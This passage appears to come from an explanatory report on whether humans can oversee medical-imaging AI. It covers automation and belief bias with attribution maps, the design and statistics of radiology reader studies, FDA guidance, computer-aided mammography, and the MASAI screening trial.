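People may also notice a problem and then defer to the machine. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured this automation bias with a fake AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, the researchers labelled each image "Normal" or "Abnormal" and presented the label as the AI's result. They deliberately mislabelled 12 images, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy lungs abnormal.

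In one session with AI, the radiologists believed the hospital would delete the AI's results. In the other two, they believed the results would stay on file, and in one of these a box marked the suspicious area whenever the label was "Abnormal". The table gives five radiologists' estimated error rates on the 12 mislabelled images. The researchers excluded the sixth radiologist, who had doubted the cover story.

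| | Missed cancers that the AI called normal | Follow-up for healthy lungs that the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI, results on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI, results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI, results on file, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The figures for missed cancers are uncertain because they come from only 20 readings per session. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.4% to 16.0% for the session without AI and 21.5% to 46.9% for the session with results on file. Still, the increase was significant in all three sessions with AI. An earlier mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, had a similar result. When a computer aid had missed a cancer, 21% of readers who used the aid said that cancer was present, compared with 46% in a separate group without it.

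Differences between the AI sessions suggest that design can reduce the bias somewhat. Radiologists ordered significantly fewer unnecessary follow-ups when they thought nobody would keep the AI's results, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine on the record feels risky. They missed significantly fewer cancers in the session with boxes.

The second result is odd because boxes appeared only on images labelled "Abnormal", so the four mislabelled cancers looked the same with and without this feature. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on marked images and left them more attention for unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice or growing suspicion of the AI could also explain the improvement.

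On the eight healthy lungs, a box gave radiologists a specific place to look when the AI was wrong. The boxes apparently did not make the false alarms more convincing, although highlights may have done so for the radiologists who described benign lung scans for Gandomkar and colleagues. The rate of unnecessary follow-ups was slightly lower with boxes (80.5%) than without them (86.0%). The paper lists this fall among its key findings, but it was not significant (p = 0.19).

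The best evidence on real attribution maps comes from the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which heatmaps did not fully protect clinicians from a biased model. Automation bias thus persists when people have maps, but it is uncertain whether maps weaken or strengthen it.

### Belief bias

Premise 3 can also fail because people judge an explanation by whether its conclusion sounds right, especially under time pressure. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates this belief bias with an argument from psychology. If all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. The argument is valid, but people call it invalid more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly.

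An overseer might make the same mistake with an attribution map. If a pneumonia detector's map covers the lungs, she may assume the model has detected an infection, because that is what she would look for there. The map would look the same if the model had responded to a chest drain in that area.

González and colleagues tested the bias with attribution maps for text, which highlight words instead of image regions. Their models answered questions about short passages. One model was accurate, and the other was deliberately bad, picking the first place in the passage where the last word of the question occurred. Participants tried to predict a model's answer, then saw the actual answer. Some saw the ten words with the highest attribution, calculated with either plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

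Without highlights, people predicted the bad model's answer only 16% of the time. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, although they had repeatedly seen the model do something else. They predicted the bad model's answer 58% of the time with Integrated Gradients highlights and 69% with gradient highlights. Maps can therefore help people set aside their own idea of a sensible answer, which is evidence against the view that belief bias makes maps useless.

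The size of the gain is hard to interpret, though, because people could see the highlights while they made their predictions. The highlights showed which words had most influenced where the model's answer began and ended, so they may often have marked the answer itself. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the maps during the test.

Belief bias also remained in some conditions where people saw maps. When the researchers added a sentence designed to fool the accurate model but not a human reader, people shown gradient highlights predicted the model's answer 49% of the time and gave the correct answer 60% of the time.

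In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the one that would perform better. When one model was accurate and the other bad, they chose correctly 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with Integrated Gradients. The researchers then replaced the bad model with a mediocre one, which scored about 20 points below the accurate one on a 100-point scale. People still chose correctly 85% of the time with gradients, but only 52% with Integrated Gradients, barely better than guessing.

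In the harder comparison, about half of the participants shown Integrated Gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% of those shown gradients. People seem to have looked for highlights that matched their own reasoning, which works when one model is absurd but not when both are fairly sensible. The husky classifier was an easy case because it relied on snow. A plausible shortcut, such as using a patient's posture to predict illness, would be harder to reject.

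### Misreading the highlights themselves

Belief can affect even how strong a highlight appears. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues asked 50 online workers to read 150 short review sentences and rate one word in each, from 1 to 7, for its importance to a model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. A red background behind each word supposedly showed its importance to the model. The researchers had assigned the colours at random, so the correct rating depended only on the shade.

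The shade had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people did broadly understand the display. But other things also had significant effects:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, probably because they had a larger coloured area.
- Words in long sentences got lower ratings.
- Emotionally strong words got higher ratings, as if people were partly rating what they themselves would have used to judge the review.
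- Ratings rose as the experiment went on.

One worker rated a full stop 3 because they could not see why it would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color". This worker made a decision error in reading an attribution map. If the model really had relied on punctuation, the worker would have seen the evidence and discounted it.

A German version with 25 participants and a fact-checking task confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time. In a third study, 60 people saw real Integrated Gradients scores and two alternative displays. Word length mattered again, but sentence length and emotional strength had no significant effect, so the distortion from word length is the best established.

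If area has a similar effect in images, people will underrate a small highlight on a metal token and overrate a large one on the lungs, even when the colours are equally strong. This is only a prediction, because the study tested text, and images differ from words in many ways.

Both alternative displays helped. One adjusted the colours to compensate for the errors a statistical model predicted, which reduced the drift in ratings over time. The other replaced the colours with bars, which removed the effect of word length. A developer could draw similar bars for an X-ray, one each for the lungs, the bones and the corners of the image. An overseer might then notice a small but important corner more easily. But software would first have to divide the image into regions, and the bars could not show what the model was using within each region.

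## How radiology tests readers with and without an aid

Some medical software marks suspicious areas on a scan, and its developers have to find out whether radiologists read scans better with the marks than without them. Anyone who wants to show attribution maps to overseers faces much the same question. The standard experiment is the multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) study, in which several readers judge a set of cases with and without the marks. It addresses the missing control groups and the reliance on very few cases that weakened many user studies of attribution maps.

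### Setting up the study

Researchers first have to establish which cases are diseased. A biopsy is the best evidence, but healthy people rarely have one, so researchers also rely on follow-up. Shen, Shamout and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound*, used both. Of the 1,024 breasts they studied, 73 had cancer confirmed by pathologists, 535 had biopsies that found only benign tissue, and 416 had no biopsy but looked benign again one to two years later.

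If neither a biopsy nor follow-up is available, a panel of experts can decide whether the patient has the disease. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of detection software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that nobody on the panel also be a reader in the study. Researchers who plant a flaw in a model avoid most of the difficulty of establishing the right answer, because they can check by experiment that the model relies on the flaw.

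The study needs both diseased and healthy cases. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened for breast cancer has it, so researchers usually include a much larger share of diseased cases. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, suggests at least 20 diseased and 20 healthy cases per reader, and at least three readers per case.

In a fully crossed design, every reader judges every case with and without the aid. Reader skill and case difficulty affect both results, so their effects cancel when researchers subtract one result from the other, as *Chapter 22 Sample size estimation for ROC studies DBM method* explains.

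For each case, the reader makes a practical decision, such as whether to call the patient back, and then rates their suspicion, often from 0 to 100. Researchers use the decisions to calculate each reader's sensitivity (the hit rate) and specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate), and the ratings to plot an ROC curve and calculate the area under it (AUC). The main result is usually the difference in AUC with and without the aid, averaged over readers.

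Readers who remember a case from the first session have an advantage in the second, so researchers leave a gap between the sessions, called a washout period. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reports that readers recognise images slightly better than chance after gaps of a few minutes to a few days, while one experiment found no conscious memory after 50 days. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks. The median gap was 14 days in the 68 experiments that the paper examined for memory bias.

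A gap between sessions can't remove the benefit of practice, so half the readers should start with the aid and half without it. In 15 of the 68 experiments, at least one condition came at the same point in the order for every reader.

### Sequential and independent reading

Researchers can save a session by using sequential reading, in which the reader judges each case alone, then sees the aid and can revise the judgement. The neurosurgeons and radiographers who tested attribution maps both worked this way. The design suits software that offers a second opinion, but the FDA warns of two biases that can make an aid look better than it is. Readers get extra time on each case, and they may be less careful at first because they know that help is coming. To discourage careless first judgements, researchers can withhold the aid on randomly chosen cases and tell the reader only after the first judgement.

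A recent experiment with chest X-ray software is subject to the first bias. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read each X-ray without the software and then again with it in the same session. The researchers compared the two readings without statistically correcting for the repeated exposure, so any gain includes the benefit of a second look.

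Sequential reading may also make an aid look worse, because people who have committed to an answer can be reluctant to change it. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2018), Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues had three radiologists assess 500 breast ultrasound cases sequentially. After a four-week washout, the radiologists reassessed 450 of the cases with the AI's output visible from the start, which is called independent reading.

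| AUC | No AI | AI after the first answer | AI from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

The improvement over no AI was significant for all three radiologists with independent reading and for none of them with sequential reading. Barinov and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias explains the difference. But the independent session always came last, so practice may explain part of it, and the paper reports no direct test of one method against the other. Earlier research on detection aids had found similar results with both designs. Barinov and colleagues suggest that a detection aid adds places to look, whereas a diagnosis can contradict a conclusion the reader has already reached.

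If they are right, the same reluctance may have affected the neurosurgeons, who saw each attribution map last. Independent reading also has drawbacks. Readers may remember cases, and changes in their judgments between sessions add noise. The FDA advises choosing the design that matches how doctors will use the software.

### Making readers mark the lesion

Radiology has its own way of scoring readers on location. In a free-response study, readers mark every spot they find suspicious and rate each mark separately. If a radiologist overlooks a cancer in the left breast but marks a harmless shadow in the right, this counts as both a missed cancer and a false mark.

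Researchers must decide beforehand how close a reader's mark has to be to a lesion to count as correct. In *One-view digital breast tomosynthesis as a stand-alone modality for breast cancer detection*, the limit was 2 cm. With a wider limit, more lucky marks count, but fewer readers lose credit for a lesion they saw and marked carelessly.

The usual summary score is the probability that a lesion has a higher rating than the highest-rated mark on a healthy scan. Suppose a reader rates one lesion 90 and another 60, and misses a third. On two healthy scans, the reader makes one mark, rated 70, on the first and none on the second. The lesion rated 90 ranks above both healthy scans, and the one rated 60 ranks above only the second. The missed lesion ranks below the first scan and ties with the second. Counting the tie as half, the lesions rank higher in 3.5 of six comparisons, so the score is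 0.58.

Patients with many lesions would otherwise dominate this score, so *Effect of reconstruction methods and x-ray tube current–time product on nodule detection* used weights that made every case count equally. As a check, the researchers also ran an ordinary ROC analysis using the highest rating on each case. A gap between the two results would suggest that readers often recognized that a patient had nodules but marked the wrong location.

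Free-response scoring also works for AI aids. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software* used it to compare readers' performance on chest X-rays with and without the software. This scoring would be harder to apply to a model's flaws, because reliance on blur or on a scanner's colour scheme has no single location to mark.

### Why more judgements may not bring more certainty

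The readers in a study are a sample of all the people who might use the aid, and the cases are a sample of all the patients they might see. Another sample of either would give a somewhat different result. For a fully crossed study with R readers and C cases,

variance of the difference in AUC ≈ 2(σ²R/R + σ²C/C + σ²E/RC)

- σ²R measures how much the aid's effect varies between readers. Some readers may benefit while others get worse.
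- σ²C measures how much the aid's effect varies between cases in a way that all readers share. The aid may make some tumours obvious to everyone and draw everyone's attention away from others.
- σ²E covers the remaining variation, including effects specific to one reader on one case, and the inconsistency of a reader who judges the same image twice.

Each term describes variation within one condition. The formula doubles their sum because a difference between two conditions has twice the variance. Differences in skill between readers cancel, so they do not appear in the formula.

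*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) uses data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI images. The images came from 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear. The average AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897, a difference of 0.044, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.088.

The published estimates imply that σ²R is about 0.0002, σ²C about 0.012 and σ²E about 0.04. Dividing them by 5, 114 and 570 gives 0.00004, 0.00011 and 0.00007. Twice their sum is 0.00043, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.021. The cases contribute the most uncertainty, and adding readers does not reduce their contribution.

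An analysis that treats every judgement as independent does not account for this, because it counts five readings of each of 114 patients as if they were readings of 570 patients. The next table uses the same estimates to show what would happen if more radiologists read the same 114 cases.

| Readers | Standard error if all judgements were independent | Standard error from the formula |
|---|---|---|
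| 5 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.015 |

With 20 readers, a difference of 0.025 would look clearly significant in the first calculation but well within the range of chance in the second. This problem affects the neurosurgeons' experiment, which included only three wrong predictions. With so few, adding more neurosurgeons could not have shown how maps affect responses to AI errors in general.

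Gallas gives an example in which fewer readings give a more precise estimate. If 20 radiologists all read the same 30 cancers and 308 healthy cases, the standard error of the AUC is 0.041. In a split-plot design, researchers divide the readers and cases into groups, and each group of readers judges only its own cases. With four groups, 80 cancers in total and the same number of healthy cases, the standard error is 0.023, with only about half as many readings.

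The number of cases a study needs also depends on which readers its conclusion covers. Hillis and Schartz calculated how many cases five readers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. The readers would need 126 cases if the conclusion applied only to them, and 213 if it applied to similar readers in general. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough for the general conclusion.

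Using separate groups of readers is less efficient. By the same calculation, eight readers who judge 134 cases in both conditions provide about as much power as 20 readers who each judge 135 cases in only one condition. Many user studies of attribution maps still used separate groups and gave each a different kind of map, often with good reason, because a participant who has learned what a model relies on can't forget it before the next condition.

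### Two ways to analyse the results

Researchers have to estimate these sources of variation from a single study. The difficulty is that an AUC belongs to a whole set of cases, so no single case has an AUC that they could compare with another's. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz solved this by giving each case a pseudovalue, which *Chapter 17 Significance Testing using the DBM Method* defines as

pseudovalue of case k = C × (AUC with all cases) − (C − 1) × (AUC without case k)

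Suppose a reader's AUC is 0.800 on 100 cases and 0.798 without one of them. The pseudovalue of that case is 100 × 0.800 − 99 × 0.798, or 0.998. It is well above 0.800 because the reader judged this case better than most. The researchers calculate a pseudovalue for every case, reader and condition. They then use analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in pseudovalues comes from the aid, the readers, the cases and their combinations.

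Obuchowski and Rockette instead analyse the AUCs directly. Five readers in two conditions give ten AUCs, and the method compares the average gain with how much the gain varies between readers. That comparison alone would overstate the evidence for the aid, because all the readers judged the same cases. If the sample happens to include many patients for whom the aid works well, all the readers' aided AUCs rise together, and their agreement looks like strong evidence.

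The method therefore adds a correction. It estimates how closely two readers' errors move together within one condition, subtracts how closely they move together across conditions, and multiplies the result by the number of readers. Researchers can estimate both quantities by leaving out one case at a time, as in the first method. If they do, and both methods calculate the AUC in the same way, the two methods are equivalent for a fully crossed study. Hillis and Schartz prefer the second because its estimates are easier to interpret and it covers designs that are not fully crossed.

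### An AI aid for prostate scans

A large recent example is *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025). Sixty-one readers from 17 countries looked for clinically significant cancer in MRI scans of 360 men, 122 of whom had it. Biopsies or surgery had confirmed the cancers, and men were counted as free of significant cancer only after at least three years of follow-up.

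The researchers used a split-plot design with six groups, so each reader judged 60 scans. In the first session, readers had the AI's help for half of the scans. Four weeks later, they judged the same scans in a new order, with the AI's help for the other half. The AI provided a score from 1 to 10 and a map of suspected tumours. This map showed the AI's prediction at each point, so it was not an attribution map.

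| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.916 |
| Sensitivity | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Specificity | 46.7% | 50.1% |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain in AUC was 0.018 to 0.049, calculated with the Obuchowski–Rockette method. Sensitivity and specificity both rose significantly, so the AI made readers more accurate rather than just more or less willing to report cancer. Less experienced readers gained more (0.053) than experts (0.018).

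This is good evidence that the AI helped readers find cancer in these patients, but much weaker evidence that they could recognise its mistakes. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.947, so readers would have done better by copying its scores. The AI had also already performed well on patients from the same project, and Twilt and colleagues did not test readers on a population where it was less accurate.

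Smaller studies of prostate scans have found less benefit. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, six readers had an AUC of 0.87 with a commercial AI system and 0.86 without it on scans of 100 patients. In *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI*, AI raised average specificity from 59.7% to 67.8% but lowered sensitivity from 90.2% to 84.5%, and readers missed an average of 8.2 cancers each with AI and 5.2 without it. AI mainly made readers more reluctant to report cancer. Those rates correspond to a rise in the criterion c from −0.52 to −0.28, while d′, which measures how well readers distinguish cancer from its absence, changed only from 1.54 to 1.48.

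### What the FDA asks for

US regulations require makers of certain detection software to show that it improves readers' performance. The FDA's guidance describes how they can do this. It is not binding, but the FDA lists the September 2022 version as final. It covers software that directs attention to possible abnormalities and excludes software for diagnosis or triage, so it would probably not apply directly to a diagnostic classifier with an attribution map. Its main recommendations would still suit a study of one:

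- Makers should compare readers who have the software with a control group or condition, usually the same kind of reading without it.
- They should fix the hypotheses, the measures of success, the scoring rules and the statistical analysis before the study starts.
- The main measure should normally come from the ROC curve or a version that takes location into account. Makers should also report sensitivity and specificity, based on readers' actual decisions and not on a cut-off that someone applies to the ratings later.
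- Readers should resemble the software's intended users, and should practise with the software and the rating scale on cases outside the study.
- Confidence intervals should account for variation between readers and between cases, and for uncertainty about the truth where it matters.
- Makers may add diseased or difficult cases, but the FDA advises against choosing cases by how well the software performs on them.

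The last recommendation would rule out selecting images where the attribution map looks convincing, which is the most obvious way to make the map look useful.

The FDA is also concerned that developers can gradually adapt software to reused test cases, even without training on them. It recommends keeping the cases away from developers, logging every use and recruiting new readers for each study. Published studies of AI aids often fail to meet even simpler standards. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found washout periods ranging from one week to six months, and four studies that reported no precaution against bias from re-reading.

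A paper's headline result may not come from aided readers. Shen and colleagues write that radiologists reduced their false positives by 37.3% "with the help of the AI", but they calculated that figure by combining the radiologists' ratings with the AI's output. It therefore does not show how radiologists would respond to the AI's advice or its attribution maps.

### Where the laboratory differs from the clinic

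Adding diseased cases to a test set changes how radiologists read it. Gallas describes VIPER, an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms from 716 women with dense breasts. Groups of 20 radiologists read sets in which 11%, 29% or 50% of the women had cancer. The ROC curves were nearly identical, but radiologists called back more women, both with and without cancer, when cancer was more common. AUC may therefore carry over from the laboratory to the clinic better than sensitivity and specificity do. VIPER doesn't show whether this holds for screening, because even its lowest prevalence was many times higher than in practice.

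Researchers can keep the prevalence of disease in the test set secret from readers, and *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists this as a feature of a good study. But a radiologist who sees cancer in every third case will soon notice that the prevalence is high. Shen and colleagues told their readers that the set contained extra cancers, but not how many.

Readers also know they are being tested. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* warns that this usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Since it affects readers both with and without the aid, comparing the two may still be fair. But alert readers miss fewer cancers on their own, which leaves fewer for the aid to catch. The bias could also favour the aid if readers examine its marks more carefully in a study than on a busy day.

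Finally, a reader's mistakes in a retrospective study don't harm patients. The FDA lists this as a reason why readers may behave differently than they do in practice, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. A radiologist might take less care, as Evans and colleagues argued, or might flag fewer doubtful cases because nobody will sue over a missed cancer.

VIPER's results also differed from those of the clinical trial that supplied its images. In that trial, digital mammography had an AUC of 0.78 for women with dense breasts, against 0.68 for film. VIPER found no significant difference between the two at any prevalence. The laboratory setting may have hidden a real advantage, but the trial may also have overstated it. VIPER used this group of women because the trial's result for them was so impressive, and unusually impressive results are often partly due to luck.

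## Computer-aided mammography: from reader studies to the clinic

Breast screening provides a long record of what happens when image-marking software moves from the laboratory into practice. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks spots on a mammogram that might be cancer, such as masses or small calcium deposits. The radiologist checks the marks and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and ten years later American radiologists were using it for most screening mammograms of women covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Large studies of everyday practice found no clear benefit from CAD.

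### Early evidence and rapid adoption

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that the early evidence came from laboratory studies of how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. Because such studies test the software alone, they can't show whether radiologists would have found the same cancers without it, or would have dismissed the correct marks along with the false ones. Similarly, checking only whether an attribution map highlights a planted hospital tag doesn't show whether the map would help a human overseer detect the flaw.

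Other laboratory studies did include readers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD. In 31 of the cases, the woman had cancer that was found after a negative screening result but before her next screening. The software made an average of 2.8 marks per case. It marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 cancer cases but also marked something in 73 of the 89 healthy ones.

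| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled | 32.2% | 42.1% |
| Healthy cases recalled | 16.9% | 23.9% |
| d′ | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| c | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The radiologists caught significantly more cancers with CAD, but each also recalled more healthy women. The last two rows, calculated from the first two, show that the criterion fell while discriminability stayed the same. In another laboratory study, *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, sensitivity rose by about three percentage points for both the seven breast radiologists and the 13 trainees.

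Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 the figure for women on Medicare was 74%. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

### Seven facilities before and after CAD

In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of more than 222,000 women at 43 mammography facilities in three states (covered at the time in AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*). Seven of the facilities introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after its introduction.

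| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Recalls and biopsies rose significantly and specificity fell significantly, but the rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance. This again looks like a change in criterion, since sensitivity and specificity give a d′ of 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after it.

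Fenton and colleagues also compared ROC curves across all 43 facilities, adjusting for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities. The AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, a significant difference, which suggests that radiologists were worse at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it when they used CAD. The comparison depends on few cancers, because radiologists read only 31,186 of the 429,345 mammograms with CAD, and only 156 of those came from women who had cancer. The researchers calculated that a reliable estimate of CAD's effect on sensitivity would require about 750,000 mammograms.

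The kind of cancer found may also have changed after the facilities introduced CAD. Detection of invasive cancers fell from 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000 mammograms, while detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, rose from 1.17 to 1.57. Neither change was significant, but the rise in in situ cancers is consistent with the software's tendency to mark calcium deposits. Because many in situ cancers grow slowly, finding more of them may save fewer lives than finding the same number of invasive ones.

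Fenton told Health Imaging it was unfortunate that CAD had spread so widely "before we are certain of its benefits" (*Study questions value of CAD for mammography*).

### A larger comparison with digital mammograms

Lehman and colleagues analysed far more data, 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about four fifths of the mammograms. Some always used it and some never did, but 107 used it for only some of their mammograms, which allowed the researchers to compare the same people with and without it.

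| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, radiologists who read both ways | 90.7% | 89.6% |

None of the differences for the whole group was significant. The confidence interval for sensitivity is still informative, because its upper end corresponds to a gain of only about one percentage point from CAD. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so inexperience does not explain them.

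Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this finding because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists also read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include roughly 230 cancers at the study's overall rate. The data are therefore good evidence that CAD did not help much, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

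### Why the marks may not have helped

Most CAD marks were false. Lehman and colleagues give an optimistic example in which CAD raises sensitivity by 20% and radiologists find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The software would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms. A radiologist would have to act on the one mark that showed an overlooked cancer and dismiss thousands of others.

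Because cancer is rare, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate means many unnecessary recalls. In the laboratory study with 19 radiologists, where about a quarter of the cases were cancers, CAD led to 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones, or about two false alarms per extra cancer. If the hit and false-alarm rates rose by the same amounts in a population where five women in 1,000 had cancer, there would be about 140 false alarms per extra cancer. Fenton and colleagues' estimate from real facilities was similar, at 157 recalls and 15 biopsies per extra cancer.

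Radiologists may also have become so used to dismissing marks that they stopped paying attention to them. This would fit a large laboratory study of digital mammograms, cited by Lehman and colleagues, in which CAD had no effect on radiologists' readings. But if radiologists had learned to ignore the marks, the extra recalls should have faded, and Fenton and colleagues found no significant change in CAD's effects over time. The facilities had used CAD for an average of only 18 months, though, so the study could have missed a slower change.

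CAD might do harm if radiologists turn on its marks before searching the whole image themselves. The marks are supposed to catch what a radiologist has overlooked, and if she starts with them, she may search the rest less carefully. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were significantly less likely to call a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. The same behaviour could explain the lower sensitivity of the 107 radiologists, but neither Fenton's team nor Lehman's measured when radiologists turned on the marks.

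Finally, radiologists may read differently in a laboratory than in the clinic. Gur and colleagues tested this in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008). Nine experienced radiologists rated mammograms that included some they had read in the clinic, and the researchers compared the new recall decisions on those images with the original ones. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their performance varied less from one radiologist to another.

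If radiologists miss fewer cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, an aid has fewer to catch there, and a laboratory study will exaggerate its benefit. This is an inference, because Gur and colleagues compared the two settings but did not compare readings with and without CAD. Radiologists also may not always do better in the clinic. Those tested by Evans and colleagues discriminated slightly worse in the hospital than in the laboratory, although that difference could have been due to chance.

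### The case for CAD

Some studies of everyday practice favoured CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a comparison by Gromet in which single readers were more sensitive with CAD and recalled only slightly more women. Gromet argued that CAD was a practical substitute for a second reader, whom most American practices could not afford.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers in a randomized British trial of 31,057 women. This design can show whether CAD can replace a second reader, but not whether one reader does better with CAD than without it.

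Supporters could also point out that Fenton's and Lehman's teams did not assign CAD at random. In Fenton's study, the facilities that adopted CAD had a lower recall rate before adoption than the others, 10.1% compared with 11.2%. Their rate later rose to 13.2%. Some of that rise could have been a return towards the average, but it went well past the average. In Lehman and colleagues' data, radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult cases. The researchers adjusted for age and several other factors, but breast density, which affects how hard a mammogram is to read, was missing for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD and 14% of those read with it.

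The software was also still developing. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues expected CAD to become more important if its designers dealt with several neglected problems. In an editorial on Fenton's study, reported by MDedge, Ferris Hall noted that it had taken two to three decades to prove that mammography screening itself saves lives.

These are good reasons not to conclude that CAD made radiologists worse, but they are not evidence that it helped. A 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, cited by Lehman and colleagues, found that CAD significantly increased recalls without significantly improving cancer detection. Fenton responded to Lehman and colleagues' results in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, calling on Congress to end Medicare payments for CAD. He also argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technologies until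 large studies prove that they work in practice.

### A randomised trial of newer AI

The strongest evidence for newer software comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

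In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations scored 8 or higher. It hid these marks at first, and Hernström and colleagues told the radiologists to turn them on only at the end of each reading.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. The researchers wanted the score to make radiologists more cautious about recalling low-risk women and readier to recall high-risk women. In signal detection terms, they wanted radiologists to use a different criterion for each level of risk, rather than a more lenient one for everyone.

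Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one, or within two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
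| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the number of false positives hardly changed. The rise in sensitivity was significant. Screening with the AI was therefore better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without, unlike screening with the older software.

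The trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of them under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This result does meet the trial's aim, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%.

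Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, especially as most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some of the others might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help show how many of the additional cancers mattered.

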